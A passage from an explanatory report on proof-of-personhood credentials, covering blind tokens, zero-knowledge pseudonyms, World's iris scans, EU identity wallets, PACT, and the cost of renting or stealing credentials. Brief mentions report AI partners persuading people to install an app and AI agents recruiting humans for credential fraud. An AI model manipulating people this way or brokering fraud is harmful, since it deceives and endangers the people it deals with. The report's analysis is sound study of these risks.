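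That would limit how often one person could visit a site, but it wouldn't help much with membership. Each token is a new random number, so the forum can't tell that two came from Nadia. If it bans an account she opened with one token, she can open another with the next. The issuer could give each person a single token for the forum, but then it would know who had asked for one, which members want to hide. The issuer also can't cancel the tokens a banned member has left, because it doesn't know which ones they are. It can only retire the key, which cancels everyone's tokens.

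### Proving possession without showing the credential

Nadia could instead reuse one credential. She can't simply show it each time, because a normal credential always carries the same signature, which would link her uses. Two employers who compared their copies of Pat's degree credential, for example, would see that they had the same applicant. A zero-knowledge proof lets Nadia show that she has a valid signature without revealing it.

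With the small numbers, Nadia has to convince a site that she knows a signature on 5 without revealing the 14:

1. She picks a random number, 8, and sends the site its cube. That is 512, which leaves 17.
2. The site tosses a coin. On heads it asks for the random number, and on tails it asks for the random number multiplied by the signature.
3. On heads, Nadia sends 8, and the site checks that 8 cubed leaves 17. On tails, she sends 8 times 14, which leaves 13. The site cubes 13, which leaves 19, and checks that 17 times 5 leaves 19 too.

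Someone without the signature can prepare an answer to either question but not to both, because anyone with both answers could divide 13 by 8 to get the signature, 14. An impostor therefore fails each round half the time and has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 rounds. The site never gets both answers about the same random number, so it can't do the division either.

In practice, the user's software replaces the coin tosses with a hash of its own first message, so the whole proof fits into one message. Nobody can predict or control the hash. Credential systems also have to hide the 5, because a site that saw the same 5 on every visit would recognise Nadia by it.

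### One person on two sites

If Nadia proved only that she held a valid credential, the forum couldn't tell how many times she had used it, and she could open a thousand accounts. To prevent this, the forum needs a pseudonym for her that stays the same whenever she comes back.

Her software can compute one from the site's name and a secret number in her credential. One method turns the name into a number, raises it to the power of the secret, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Suppose Nadia's secret is 6 and the fixed number is 23. If the forum's name becomes 3, her software computes 3 to the 6th power, which is 729 and leaves a remainder of 16. If a second-hand marketplace's name becomes 4, it computes 4 to the 6th power, which is 4,096 and leaves 2. With numbers of a realistic size, there is no known practical way for an ordinary computer to work out the secret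 from these results, or to tell that they belong to the same person. Nadia's software also sends a zero-knowledge proof that it used the secret in a credential the issuer had signed, so she can't make up a new secret for each account.

Nadia joins the forum under the number 16 and sells a bicycle on the marketplace under the number 2. The forum's moderators later catch her advertising a quack cure and ban 16. She returns with a new email address and a new laptop, but her credential still produces 16, so the forum turns her away. Her marketplace account is unaffected. The forum couldn't warn the marketplace about her, because it doesn't know which account is hers. The issuer couldn't help either, because it knows that Nadia has a credential but doesn't know her secret.

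The issuer must therefore sign the secret without seeing it, and the secret must be hard to guess. A passport number would be a bad choice. If it has nine digits, there are only a billion possibilities, and an ordinary computer could try them all in minutes to see which one gave 16.

But Nadia can lose a secret that only she knows. If her phone breaks and the issuer lets her start again with a new secret, the forum won't recognize her and its ban will no longer work. She could also lie and say that her phone broke. Refusing replacements would punish honest people who lose their phones. Encrypted backups would help honest users, and a limit of one replacement a year would at least slow down dishonest ones. Nadia could also come back with a credential from another issuer, if the forum accepts several.

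The software can add other things to the calculation, or leave out the site's name:

| Combined with the secret | Result |
|---|---|
| Site's name | One account per site, and a ban lasts as long as the secret does |
| Site's name and the month | A new pseudonym every month, so bans lapse |
| Site's name and a number from 1 to 3 | Up to three accounts, which the site can't link |
| Name of a poll | One vote per person, since a second vote produces the same value |
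| Month only | One use a month across all sites, but sites that compare values can match their users |

When the result is meant to catch a second use, as in the poll, it is called a nullifier. According to Porcelli, one limitation of MoLE, a draft protocol for browsers, is that its nullifier depends on the credential and the period but not on the site.

### One-time tokens or reusable proofs

Two newer designs fall between the one-time token and the permanent pseudonym. The holder of an Anonymous Rate-limited Credential (ARC) visits the issuer once and can then show the credential a fixed number of times. Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) contain a hidden counter. When Nadia shows hers, a zero-knowledge proof assures the site that the counter has not run out, and the site gives her an updated credential for next time. The site can lower the counter if she behaves suspiciously, though it never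 sees the counter's value. It can also cut her off by declining to give her the next credential. Mozilla, Cloudflare and the developers of Chrome are sketching a browser system called PACT around this idea.

The times in the table are totals for the issuer and the site, worked out from Cloudflare's measurements.

| Method | Can a site link one person's visits? | Server time for 1,000 uses | Can a site cut one person off? |
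|---|---|---|---|
| One-time token (blind RSA) | No | 2.7 seconds | No |
| ARC | No | 0.7 seconds | No |
| ACT | No | 1.8 seconds | Yes, by not renewing |
| Proof with a site pseudonym | Yes, but not to visits elsewhere | Depends on the system | Yes, by banning the pseudonym |

The issuer does almost all the work for a blind RSA token, taking 2.69 milliseconds to sign it. The site takes only 0.037 milliseconds to check it, compared with 0.74 for an ARC, so tokens may still suit a busy site better. Another drawback of ACT is that Nadia can't use her credential for several requests at once, because she must wait for each renewal before she can show it again.

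A faster kind of one-time token would need about 0.16 seconds for 1,000 uses, but only a server with the issuer's secret key can check it. The same is true of ARC and ACT in their current form. This works for a company that checks its own tokens, but not when a government office issues them and an illness forum checks them, because a forum with the office's secret key could issue credentials to anyone. Blind RSA tokens avoid this problem because anyone can check them with the public key.

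The site pseudonym seems the best choice for the forum. Members already expect the forum to recognise them from one visit to the next, so they give up little, and moderators can enforce bans. A news site that only wants to limit how many articles one visitor can download doesn't need to recognise anyone, so tokens are enough.

### What phones can do now

Zero-knowledge proofs about identity documents are now fast enough for everyday use. With Longfellow, a scheme by Frigo and shelat, a phone can prove in less than a second that its user holds a genuine mobile identity document that is tied to that phone and has not expired or been revoked. The issuing authority doesn't have to change anything, because the proof works with the ordinary signature already on the document.

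According to Porcelli, the published version of Longfellow has to reveal at least one detail from the document, and the European specification that adopts it leaves out pseudonyms. The proof can therefore show that a visitor has an identity document, but not that this is the visitor's only account. The EU's reference wallet, the model app for its digital identity scheme, doesn't have Longfellow switched on, although its underlying software library includes it as an option.

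EU rules require wallets to create a separate pseudonym for each site that asks. But under the current design, a user can have several pseudonyms at one site, or delete one and get another, so Nadia could get round the forum's ban in a few seconds. The wallet's designers have kept a limit on pseudonyms as a requirement for later, but no released version has one.

The whole combination exists outside government wallets. World, a company that enrols people by scanning their irises, uses zero-knowledge proofs with a separate nullifier for each purpose. In September 2026 it published free software for making these proofs on phones (McConvey, 2026, *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs*).

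### What a site can still see

Nadia may be known as 16 on one site and 2 on another, but if she visits both from home, they see the same network address. Porcelli concludes that only Tor removes this link. Adler and colleagues add that the credential does not stop sites from recognising a browser by its settings, or data brokers from combining the data they hold. Sites could make users somewhat harder to track by no longer asking for email addresses or phone numbers, which people tend to reuse.

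Timing can also reveal who someone is. Suppose 10,000 people collected tokens under the same key this month, but only three did so in the minute before a new account appeared on the forum. If the issuer and the forum compare their logs, and guess that the new member used a token right after collecting it, they can narrow the 10,000 down to three. Nadia's software can prevent this by collecting tokens well before she needs them.

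A dishonest issuer could also sign Nadia's tokens with a key it used for nobody else. The signature would still be blind, but the key would identify her wherever she used a token. Porcelli's remedy is for the user's software to accept only keys on a public list that is the same for everyone.

Even an honest issuer's name can narrow down who the holder might be, for example when the issuer is a small town's office or a patients' association. Zero-knowledge proofs can also hide the issuer's name, by showing that the credential came from one of the issuers the site accepts without showing which one. Mozilla wants PACT to work this way but acknowledges that it makes a careless issuer harder to catch. If one of ten issuers gives credentials to bots, the site can detect the abuse but can't tell which issuer is responsible. The site also has to give every newcomer the same access, which in practice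 means the access it would give to someone from the least reliable issuer. As a solution, Mozilla suggests that browsers send encrypted reports that reveal only totals for each issuer.

### Could AI forge a credential?

The assumption that AI can't forge the cryptography became less certain in 2026, when AI systems began to find weaknesses that experts had missed. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. Birch (2026) writes in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that HAWK had survived two years of expert review. For the smallest test version, the attack cut the work of recovering a secret key from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the US standards process. No product used it, so no credentials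 were at risk.

On 30 November Anthropic published a new quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards meant to replace RSA and similar systems before quantum computers can break them. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, calls the scale of the attack "galactic". Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations even against the weakest versions of the standards. The panel expects researchers to improve the attack, but nobody knows whether they can make it practical. Rumours that AI had broken RSA were false.

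None of these published results would help anyone forge a blind RSA token. Two days later, however, US security agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", though without "an immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. According to Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the warning was prompted by unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic, separate from the November papers. Because the agencies didn't identify the systems and the findings are unpublished, outsiders can't check whether any of the affected systems matter for personhood credentials. The National Security Agency's guidance suggests 3,072-bit RSA keys as a stopgap for systems that can't switch yet, whereas the tokens Cloudflare measured use 2,048-bit keys.

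The threat from quantum computers is better understood. A large enough one, which is still years away, could factor the issuer's public number, as anyone can factor 33, and work out the secret key. The computer's owner could then sign tokens for any number of people who don't exist. The issuer might not notice for some time, because it never sees the genuine tokens it signs. It could check by comparing the number of tokens it had signed with the number of different tokens sites had received.

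Quantum computers would affect old records differently depending on the method. Cloudflare's *Policy, privacy and post-quantum* (2025) notes that with some schemes, including blind RSA, a quantum computer could forge new credentials but couldn't link past ones to their owners. This is because every token fits every visit, as in the small example. Pseudonyms like Nadia's don't have this protection. A quantum computer could recover her secret, 6, from her forum pseudonym, 16, and then work out that her marketplace pseudonym was 2. Software could avoid this by hashing a long random secret together with the site's name, but a zero-knowledge proof that the hash is correct takes much more computation.

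Quantum-resistant credentials exist, but they are large. One design that Cloudflare reviewed in 2025 took 660 milliseconds to produce a 112-kilobyte proof, whereas a blind RSA token is 300 bytes. It was also built on a modified version of ML-DSA, the signature standard that the November attack concerns. Another design needed just under 80 kilobytes and about half a second. A third approach would need only 7.5 kilobytes and less than 50 milliseconds, but it provided only a blind signature, not a complete credential.

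An issuer can probably wait for better designs before replacing its signatures, as long as it switches before anyone can break the current ones. Personhood credentials expire, so holders can get the new kind at their next renewal, and someone who breaks the old key after that gains nothing. Protecting pseudonyms is more urgent, because a forum and a marketplace could keep today's records until a quantum computer can match the pseudonyms in them.

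## Who should vouch that someone is a person?

Blind signatures and zero-knowledge proofs can hide Nadia's name from the illness forum, but they can't correct an issuer's mistakes. If an issuer gave her ten credentials, or gave one to a program, the cryptography would protect those credentials just as well. The issuer therefore needs evidence that each applicant is a person and hasn't enrolled before. That evidence, the root of trust, can come from the applicant's body, government records, an existing account, or other people who vouch for the applicant.

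| Root of trust | Who misses out | How one person might enrol twice | Who can refuse or revoke | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris scan (World) | People far from a scanner or without a usable iris | By giving a second scan that fails to match the first | The company behind the scanners | About 18 million people |
| Government identity (EU wallet) | People without European papers or a suitable phone | With papers from two countries, or several pseudonyms | The state | Apps in a few countries |
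| Existing account (PACT) | People with no account that other sites accept | With a second account or phone number | Each company, for its own customers | None yet |
| Other people (BrightID, Idena) | People who know no members | Through a second set of acquaintances, or a paid stand-in | Other members, and the software that weighs their word | Small networks |

### Iris scans

Alex Blania and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, founded Tools for Humanity, the company behind World, in 2019. To enrol, a person looks into an Orb, a sphere roughly the size of a football. Birchall explains in *How to save the internet* (2026) that the Orb photographs the iris and face, and that software turns the pattern of the iris into a code of 12,800 digits. The company says it sends the encrypted pictures to the person's phone and then deletes them.

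A system that checks for duplicates can't delete everything, because it needs some trace of every earlier visitor. World's design splits each iris code into random-looking shares held by separate organisations. Together, these organisations can check whether a new code matches an old one, although none of them holds a readable code.

Two pictures of the same eye never give exactly the same code, because the light and the position of the eyelids vary. The software therefore counts how many of the zeros and ones differ between two codes. It can't compare hashes of the codes, because changing one digit changes the whole hash. Codes from different eyes differ in about half their digits, as two long series of coin tosses would, while codes from the same eye differ in far fewer, so the developers set a cut-off between the two.

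Occasionally, two different people's codes will be similar enough to count as a match. The software compares each newcomer with everyone who has already enrolled, so the risk of a false match grows as more people enrol. The table shows the chance that the system wrongly refuses an honest newcomer at two invented error rates.

| People already enrolled | One false match per billion comparisons | One false match per trillion comparisons |
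|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 18 million | 1.8% | 0.002% |
| 8 billion | 99.97% | 0.8% |

A phone that recognises its owner's face makes only one comparison, so it can work with a much higher error rate than a system that checks each newcomer against everyone enrolled. If World used face-recognition software that only just met NIST's limit of one false match in 10,000, the next person to sign up would falsely match about 1,800 of the 18 million people already enrolled.

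If each eye gives one false match per million comparisons and the errors are independent, requiring both eyes to match would reduce false matches to one per trillion. Even then, the system would wrongly refuse about 32 million people by the time 8 billion had applied. They would struggle to appeal because their only evidence of who they are would be the eyes that were mistaken for someone else's.

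A stricter cut-off also reduces false matches, but it makes it easier to enrol twice. The software can catch repeat visitors only by matching them to their own earlier codes, so the chance of missing one doesn't fall as enrolment grows. If it misses 1% of repeat visitors, 1,000 people who each go back once will get about ten extra credentials in total. World therefore has to choose between refusing more honest people and admitting more duplicates, a choice that gets harder as enrolment grows.

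### How widely companies use World

About 17.9 million people had signed up for World by April 2026, including about 1.1 million in North America, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services*. In June, Birchall still put the figure at nearly 18 million. That is about 0.2% of the world's population, so a site that accepted only World would turn away almost everyone.

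In October World made its app available in more than 150 countries, but EconoTimes reports in *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) that "Proof of Human" still requires a visit to an Orb. Where there is no Orb, users can choose a weaker check based on a selfie or a government document. Each company decides which of the three checks to accept, so a World check on one service may prove much less than on another. A selfie is poor evidence that somebody has only one account, for the same reason that face recognition would produce so many false matches.

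Many of the partnerships World announced in April were still plans or trials. Tinder was extending a pilot from Japan to the United States, Docusign was testing World as evidence that a human had signed a document, and Zoom planned to use it against deepfakes. In October, *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) reported that Zoom was adopting a blue badge for participants who had passed World's checks. Two investment firms, Bain Capital and VanEck, were also adopting the system and would keep Orbs in their offices to enrol staff.

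According to Nusca's newsletter, the Zoom badge signals both that participants are human and that they are who they claim to be. The app compares the user's face with the record from the Orb. A match can show that the participant is the person who enrolled, but not that this person is, for example, a company's finance chief. An employer that enrols its own staff can link the enrolled person to a job, but someone who meets a stranger on Zoom can't.

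World may be most useful in sales where the seller needs to limit how much each person can buy. The musician Anderson .Paak used its ticketing tool to reserve 1,000 concert tickets for verified humans, and the tool reportedly blocked more than 100,000 attempts by bots. The company's announcements deserve some caution, though, because it also promoted a partnership with Bruno Mars that his team says nobody had ever discussed with them.

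### Government identity

Governments have already enrolled most of their residents, so an issuer that relies on their records doesn't need to build scanners. EU law requires every member state to offer a free digital identity wallet, an app that can hold an identity card, a driving licence and other documents. Each wallet contains a signed record called person identification data (PID), which must be unique within the member state. Someone with papers from two countries could therefore have two PIDs.

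The deadline for the wallets is 24 December 2026, and most countries will miss it. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that only three countries had delivered a wallet. In early December a senior Latvian official, Gatis Ozols, said that practically no country would be on time, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). He may have left out those three, because an app can be in public use before it completes the formal EU process. The European Commission is still working on the certification requirements.

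The next table is based on the tracker *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption* (2026), last updated on 26 October.

| Stage | Member states |
|---|---|
| Public app, EU notification pending | Denmark, France, Italy |
| Public pilot | Austria, Cyprus, Germany, Ireland, Netherlands, Poland |
| Closed pilot | Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Czechia, Estonia, Finland, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden |

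These categories can overstate a country's progress. Denmark's public app still lacks some of the required functions. eID Easy, a company that connects businesses to digital identity wallets, found no official confirmation that Cyprus, Hungary or Portugal would upgrade their existing identity apps (*EU Digital Identity Wallets as of August 3, 2026*, 2026). Romania may be further along than the table shows, because its entry dates from August and Liang reported the launch of its wallet in September (*Europe’s digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout*, 2026).

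Germany plans to launch its wallet on 2 January 2027 with about 40 partners, according to *d-you* (2026), a press release from the country's digital ministry (BMDS). Czechia may not start full operation until the first quarter, and Latvia expects to launch in the first half of the year. Sweden's roadmap schedules its certified wallet for 2029.

The wallets also have to work with one another. Biometric Update reported that, in one round of tests, 74% of 570 trials between wallets succeeded, but only 44% of 101 trials against the EU's reference software did. Fewer than a quarter of member states took part with working wallet apps, so these results are weak evidence about the rest.

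### From a wallet to anonymous tokens

Even a finished wallet would not solve the forum's problem by itself. A PID that Nadia presented in the ordinary way would let sites link her visits. From 24 December, any organisation that wants to request data from a wallet must also register, which is a lot to ask of a small forum. Porcelli, in a design last revised on 31 October 2026, puts one registered issuer between the wallet and the sites:

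1. Once a month, say, Nadia's browser asks the issuer for tokens. The issuer asks her wallet for proof of a valid PID, without her name or other details, and for the pseudonym that the wallet uses with this issuer.
2. The issuer checks the government's signature and whether the PID is still valid. It records only the pseudonym and how often she has collected tokens.
3. The issuer blindly signs a fixed number of tokens, and her browser stores them.
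4. When she visits a participating site, her browser hands over one token. The site checks it with the issuer's public key, without contacting the issuer or the wallet, and lets her in for a limited time.

Porcelli interprets the law to mean that sites which see only tokens don't have to register. The EU's age-verification system uses a similar arrangement and is based on the same assumption.

The number of sessions, N, that a person can open on one site each month has a simple limit:

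N ≤ k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ

Each k is the number of tokens that one of the site's accepted issuers gives a person. If the forum accepts two issuers, which give out 30 and 20 tokens, Nadia can open at most 50 sessions. A site can also limit what happens in each session. If it allows 60 pages an hour for two hours per session, Nadia can view at most 6,000 pages a month. Someone copying a million pages a month would need tokens from 167 people.

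This limit assumes that every issuer is honest and that each person has only one pseudonym per issuer. The second condition doesn't hold yet, because wallets don't limit pseudonyms, and Nadia could also install a second wallet. According to the tracker's page on *Germany*, pseudonymous logins will come only after the January launch, so a German issuer would at first have no pseudonym to count by. Until this changes, Porcelli's design can show that there is a person behind a visitor, but not how many visitors one person controls.

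Like other one-time tokens, Porcelli's give the forum no way to ban Nadia. A dishonest site can also reuse a token she gives it at another site that accepts tokens from the same issuer. Her browser can prevent this by getting a token made for one site, but then the issuer learns when she is about to visit a site.

The design excludes anyone without a PID or a suitable phone. It also gives the state some control over who can take part. If a government revokes Nadia's PID, she can't collect more tokens, though those she already has work until the issuer changes its key. Changing keys less often would protect people from sudden exclusion, but it would keep a dishonest issuer's tokens valid for longer. An issuer that signed tokens without checking anyone could let machines into every site that trusted it. Porcelli leaves open who should maintain the list of trusted issuers.

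### Existing accounts

In June 2026 Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify announced Private Access Control Tokens (PACT). PACT would let a site that already knows a user vouch for that user elsewhere. The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* reports that the partners plan to submit it for standardisation but have given no date for its use.

Suppose Nadia pays for a VPN, a service that hides her network address. Many sites block VPN users because they can't tell a customer from an attacker. Under PACT, the VPN company is what Mozilla calls an Anchor, and it gives her browser endorsements. When she first visits a shop, her browser exchanges one endorsement for the shop's own credential, without revealing which Anchor vouched for her. If she has no endorsement, the shop can fall back on a CAPTCHA or a login, so she is no worse off than today.

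An endorsement shows that somebody has something that would be expensive to obtain thousands of times, such as a subscription or a phone number, but not that a human is using the browser. An AI agent can carry its user's credentials, and an agent's operator can act as an Anchor and vouch for its own agents. The design therefore doesn't support The Next Web's description of the token as proof that "a real person is behind the session". The token certifies traffic that a site may want, whether or not a human produced it.

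This is enough for Mozilla's purpose, which is to stop abuse that depends on volume. If a site accepts only an endorsement that requires a $5 monthly subscription, 1,000 identities cost $5,000 a month, far more than 1,000 solved CAPTCHAs. But if the site also accepts endorsements from free accounts, attackers can get identities more cheaply.

Porcelli objects that these signals cost an attacker no more than an ordinary user. Mozilla makes the same observation about subscriptions but sees it as an advantage. They disagree because they have different aims. A shop can tolerate a customer with two subscriptions, and an attacker who needs thousands will find them expensive. But in an online poll with one vote per person, anyone who paid for a second subscription could vote twice.

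Mozilla prefers to rely on people's accounts rather than checks on their devices. Google planned to let websites check whether a visitor's browser, operating system and device were approved, but abandoned the plan in 2023. Apple has vouched for users of its own devices since 2022. Both approaches give manufacturers a say over which software people may use to browse the web. PACT would let many companies vouch for people, so someone whose VPN provider closed their account could still rely on their email provider.

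### The word of other people

A network's members can also vouch for who is real. In BrightID, members record whom they know and how well, and newcomers who don't know anyone can meet members on a group video call. Software then examines the pattern of connections. An attacker can create thousands of accounts that vouch for one another, but needs real members to connect those accounts to the rest of the network. SybilGuard, an older research system, relied on the same idea.

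Suppose 1,000 honest members have ten genuine connections each, and an attacker with 5,000 fake accounts has persuaded honest members to accept 20 connections from them. The software starts with an honest member and follows connections at random. Each step has about a 0.2% chance of crossing into the fake accounts, so a 20-step walk has only about a 4% chance of reaching them. The software can therefore treat the fakes as a separate cluster. If the attacker makes 2,000 such connections instead, the chance rises to about 97%, and the software can no longer separate the fakes from the honest members.

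This method works only as long as faking a friendship takes more effort than faking an account. AI makes that less certain, because one operator can now befriend thousands of members at once. Nearly half the participants in Gressel and colleagues' WhatsApp experiment installed an app at their AI partner's request, and vouching for it as an acquaintance would probably have seemed no harder. Members could insist on meeting in person before vouching for anyone, but that would bring back much of the effort of pseudonym parties.

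The software can also mistake real people for fakes. A group of recent immigrants may know one another well but have few connections to other members, which is the pattern the software flags. Someone with no friends in the network may not get in at all. No single organisation decides to exclude these people, so it's unclear whom they could ask to reconsider.

Online ceremonies, such as Idena's simultaneous tests, don't require participants to know each other. But Idena members rented out the keys to their accounts. Ohlhaver and colleagues, cited by Porcelli, found that by May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of the accounts. Idena's tests may well have counted people correctly, but they didn't ensure that each person controlled their own account.

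### One issuer or several?

A single issuer that never made mistakes could limit everyone to one credential. SybilGuard's developers accepted that a central authority could easily control Sybil attacks, for instance by using government-issued numbers. But they doubted that people everywhere would trust the same authority, and expected demands for sensitive information to drive users away. Adler and colleagues worry about the power a single issuer would have, which is another argument for having several.

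Competition would also help people whom one issuer can't serve. Suppose one issuer excludes 10% of people and another excludes 20%. If the two exclusions are unrelated, only 2% of people can't use either. In practice the gain will often be smaller, since someone without identity papers may also lack a recent phone or a paid subscription. If the second issuer excludes everyone the first does, 10% still can't use either. A site therefore gains more from accepting issuers with different roots of trust than from accepting several that all check passports.

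The drawback of having several issuers is that one person can get credentials from more than one of them and use these to open extra accounts. The issuers could prevent this by comparing their records, but they would have to share iris codes or identity details, which would undo much of the privacy that separate issuers provide.

Accepting more issuers also raises the chance that one of them will fail. If each has a 5% chance per year of a serious failure, such as a stolen key or a corrupt employee, and the failures are independent, a site that accepts five issuers has a 23% chance per year that at least one will fail. The site can drop the failed issuer and keep the other four, whereas a site that relied on a single issuer would have no check left. But until somebody notices the failure, an attacker may be able to create any number of accounts.

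A site could reduce both risks by asking for credentials from two different issuers and accepting each credential only once. Somebody with credentials from all five issuers could then open two accounts instead of five, and one corrupt issuer couldn't admit a machine by itself. But people who can get only one credential would be shut out. Requiring two may be reasonable for a vote on how to spend money, but the illness forum would do better to ask for one and accept that a few members will have several accounts.

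## What happens when a proof is sold, stolen or lent to an AI agent?

Even with honest issuers and unbroken cryptography, the illness forum can't be sure who is using Nadia's account. Her credential shows that a person once enrolled and that whoever is online now can use that person's secret, but not that they are the same person. Nadia may have sold the secret, rented it out, lost it to a thief or given it to an AI agent that writes her posts, and the forum would receive the same valid proof in each case. Porcelli accepts that a site can't tell a rented token from one its owner lent to a helpful program.

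### Sold and rented accounts

In 2023 a black market developed around World, then called Worldcoin, which had about 1.7 million users. Gizmodo cited a report that people in mainland China, where the company didn't operate, were buying iris data from people in Cambodia, Kenya and elsewhere for as little as $30. The company replied that sellers were passing on verified World IDs, not iris scans. That makes little difference to a site, because someone who controls a verified ID can use it without the seller's iris. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* reports that the company had detected several hundred cases of fraud. That is a tiny share of its users, but it excludes any cases the company missed.

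Buying an account is risky, since the seller may keep a copy of the secret key. Idena, the network whose members all took tests at the same time, deliberately increased that risk. It locked a fifth of each account's earnings inside the account. Anyone with the key could withdraw that money, which also cancelled the account, so a seller could take the buyer's payment and then empty the account. Members also had to pass a new test every one to three weeks, so a buyer would have needed somebody to keep taking tests for every account. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) reports that Idena discouraged sales during the period it studied, from August 2019 to May 2022.

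Renting replaced selling. Each test gave people two minutes to solve six puzzles whose pictures told a story in one order but not in another. Bots couldn't solve them at the time, so operators paid people to take the tests and kept the keys. One Russian operator admitted in December 2020 to finding more than 500 participants, and an Indonesian one later had over 1,400 paid accounts. Some operators used altered software that hid the key, so participants may not have known they had one.

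The profits came from Idena's rewards. An account earned a median of $14 per round for at most half an hour's work, while the median hourly wage was about $0.72 in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia. An operator who paid an Indonesian participant a full hour's wage would have kept more than $13 per round, before other costs.

In March 2021 Idena began letting accounts join pools openly, so that an operator could do the technical work without holding anyone's key, but key sharing continued. Between June 2021 and May 2022, pools of more than 15 accounts grew from 22% to 61% of the network. Ohlhaver and colleagues examined the 31 largest pools and found signs of shared keys in all of them, such as many accounts making the same transaction at the same moment. Some pools had the same operator, so the 31 pools belonged to 23 entities, which held about 40% of accounts. Three of these entities held about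 19%.

Shared keys are good evidence of control but weaker evidence of exploitation, because some participants may have shared them for convenience. The paper infers that most did not, partly because almost nobody advertised such a service or complained about one. Two of its three authors held Idena's tokens, and one of them founded the network, but they had little to gain from showing that puppeteers had captured it. For a site that wants one independent voice per person, the 40% is a serious failure even if every participant was content with the arrangement.

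### Theft and coercion

A thief can steal an identity before its owner has a credential. NASCUS's *Dark Web Identity Trading in Cheap ‘Full Identity Packs’ Undermine Biometric Security* (2026) describes criminals selling a scan of an identity document with a matching selfie for about the price of a takeaway meal. If an issuer enrols people remotely, a thief could use these to get a credential in the victim's name. The limit of one credential per person makes this worse for the victim, who later applies and finds that the issuer has already enrolled someone in their name. An in-person appeal could settle who the real applicant is, but the issuer couldn't trace what the thief had done in the meantime.

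A thief can also copy the secret from someone's phone after they enrol. Porcelli points out that a program that takes tokens without consent gets no more than the owner's allowance. This limits the damage from one theft, but an attacker with malware on 10,000 phones would get 10,000 identities without paying to rent them.

Coercion is harder to detect because the right person enrols and passes every check. An abusive partner can hold the victim's phone, and a syndicate that already forces trafficked workers to run romance scams could force them to enrol too. An Egyptian pool operator on Idena shared a video of children taking part. Ohlhaver and colleagues couldn't tell whether the children were paid or thought they were playing a game.

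Someone who escapes from a coercer needs a way to cancel the old credential and get a new one. Allowing this also makes buying credentials riskier, because any seller can go back to the issuer and cancel and replace the one they sold. World's white paper said people could replace a credential by returning to an Orb, but the company had not yet introduced the option in December 2023. The drawback, as in the earlier example of Nadia's broken phone, is that a banned member can use a replacement to come back.

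### The price of 10,000 accounts

People can sell, rent out or lose only as many tokens as issuers give them. If a forum accepts three issuers, which give each person 5, 10 and 1 tokens a month, each person's tokens allow at most 5 + 10 + 1 = 16 appearances there a month. Renting tokens out doesn't raise that limit, because the owner can't also use those tokens on the forum.

*The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* proposes judging such systems by what an attacker must pay for each additional identity. If each person can have only one account, an attacker who wants 10,000 accounts needs 10,000 people, which costs $20,000 at a hypothetical rent of $2 each. If the forum lets each of a person's 16 tokens open an account, and people still charge $2 for all 16, the attacker needs only 625 people and $1,250. Larger allowances are convenient for honest members, but they make an attack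 cheaper in the same proportion.

Many sites rely on a code sent to a phone number, which is a much weaker check because one party can own thousands of numbers. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* tracked what vendors charge to verify a fake account this way. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.10 in Britain, $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo ID. At those prices, 10,000 accounts would cost $1,000 in Britain and $49,300 in Japan. The listed prices may understate the real cost because some codes fail. In tests on fake US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's codes worked only 21% of the time, while another's worked more than 90% of the time.

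A rent of $2 per account would deter abuse that earns little per account. A spammer who makes $0.50 from each account before moderators close it would earn $5,000 from 10,000 accounts but pay $20,000 in rent. Sellers of cheap fake reviews and followers would also lose money.

It would do much less against a political campaign, whose backers don't expect a profit and may consider $20,000 cheap. In the month before 61 national elections, the price of a fake account rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. This suggests that some buyers will pay more when an account matters to them, although we can't tell from prices who the buyers are.

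The price of renting a credential does not deter someone committing a single high-value fraud. The people who stole US$25 million from Arup would have needed a handful of identities at most, and a romance scammer can take one victim's savings with one account. Requiring a credential helps against these criminals mainly by making bans last, and even then they can rent another credential.

The attacker must also find, instruct and pay 10,000 people, any of whom might expose the scheme. Idena's operators managed hundreds or low thousands, so 10,000 would be a lot for one group to manage. Software may make recruiting easier. Porcelli cites a study of a marketplace where AI agents offer human workers paid tasks, including credential fraud, for a median of $25. At that price, hiring 10,000 people would cost $250,000.

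These calculations depend on the issuer recognising someone who comes back for more tokens, and it can't do that while EU wallets let people delete and replace their pseudonyms. Suppose Nadia collects her five tokens, deletes her pseudonym and asks again. The issuer takes her for a new customer and signs five more. If each round took 20 seconds, she could collect 10,000 tokens in about 11 hours, so an attacker would need one person instead of thousands.

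The issuer could instead recognise the signed government record that her wallet shows at each visit. But Porcelli's design is meant to avoid that kind of tracking, and the method would fail once wallets used a fresh copy of the record each time. A lasting solution is for the wallet to calculate the pseudonym from something fixed in the record, so that it would produce the same pseudonym again if she deleted the first. People with several wallets would need the same pseudonym in all of them.

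### Making a proof harder to pass on

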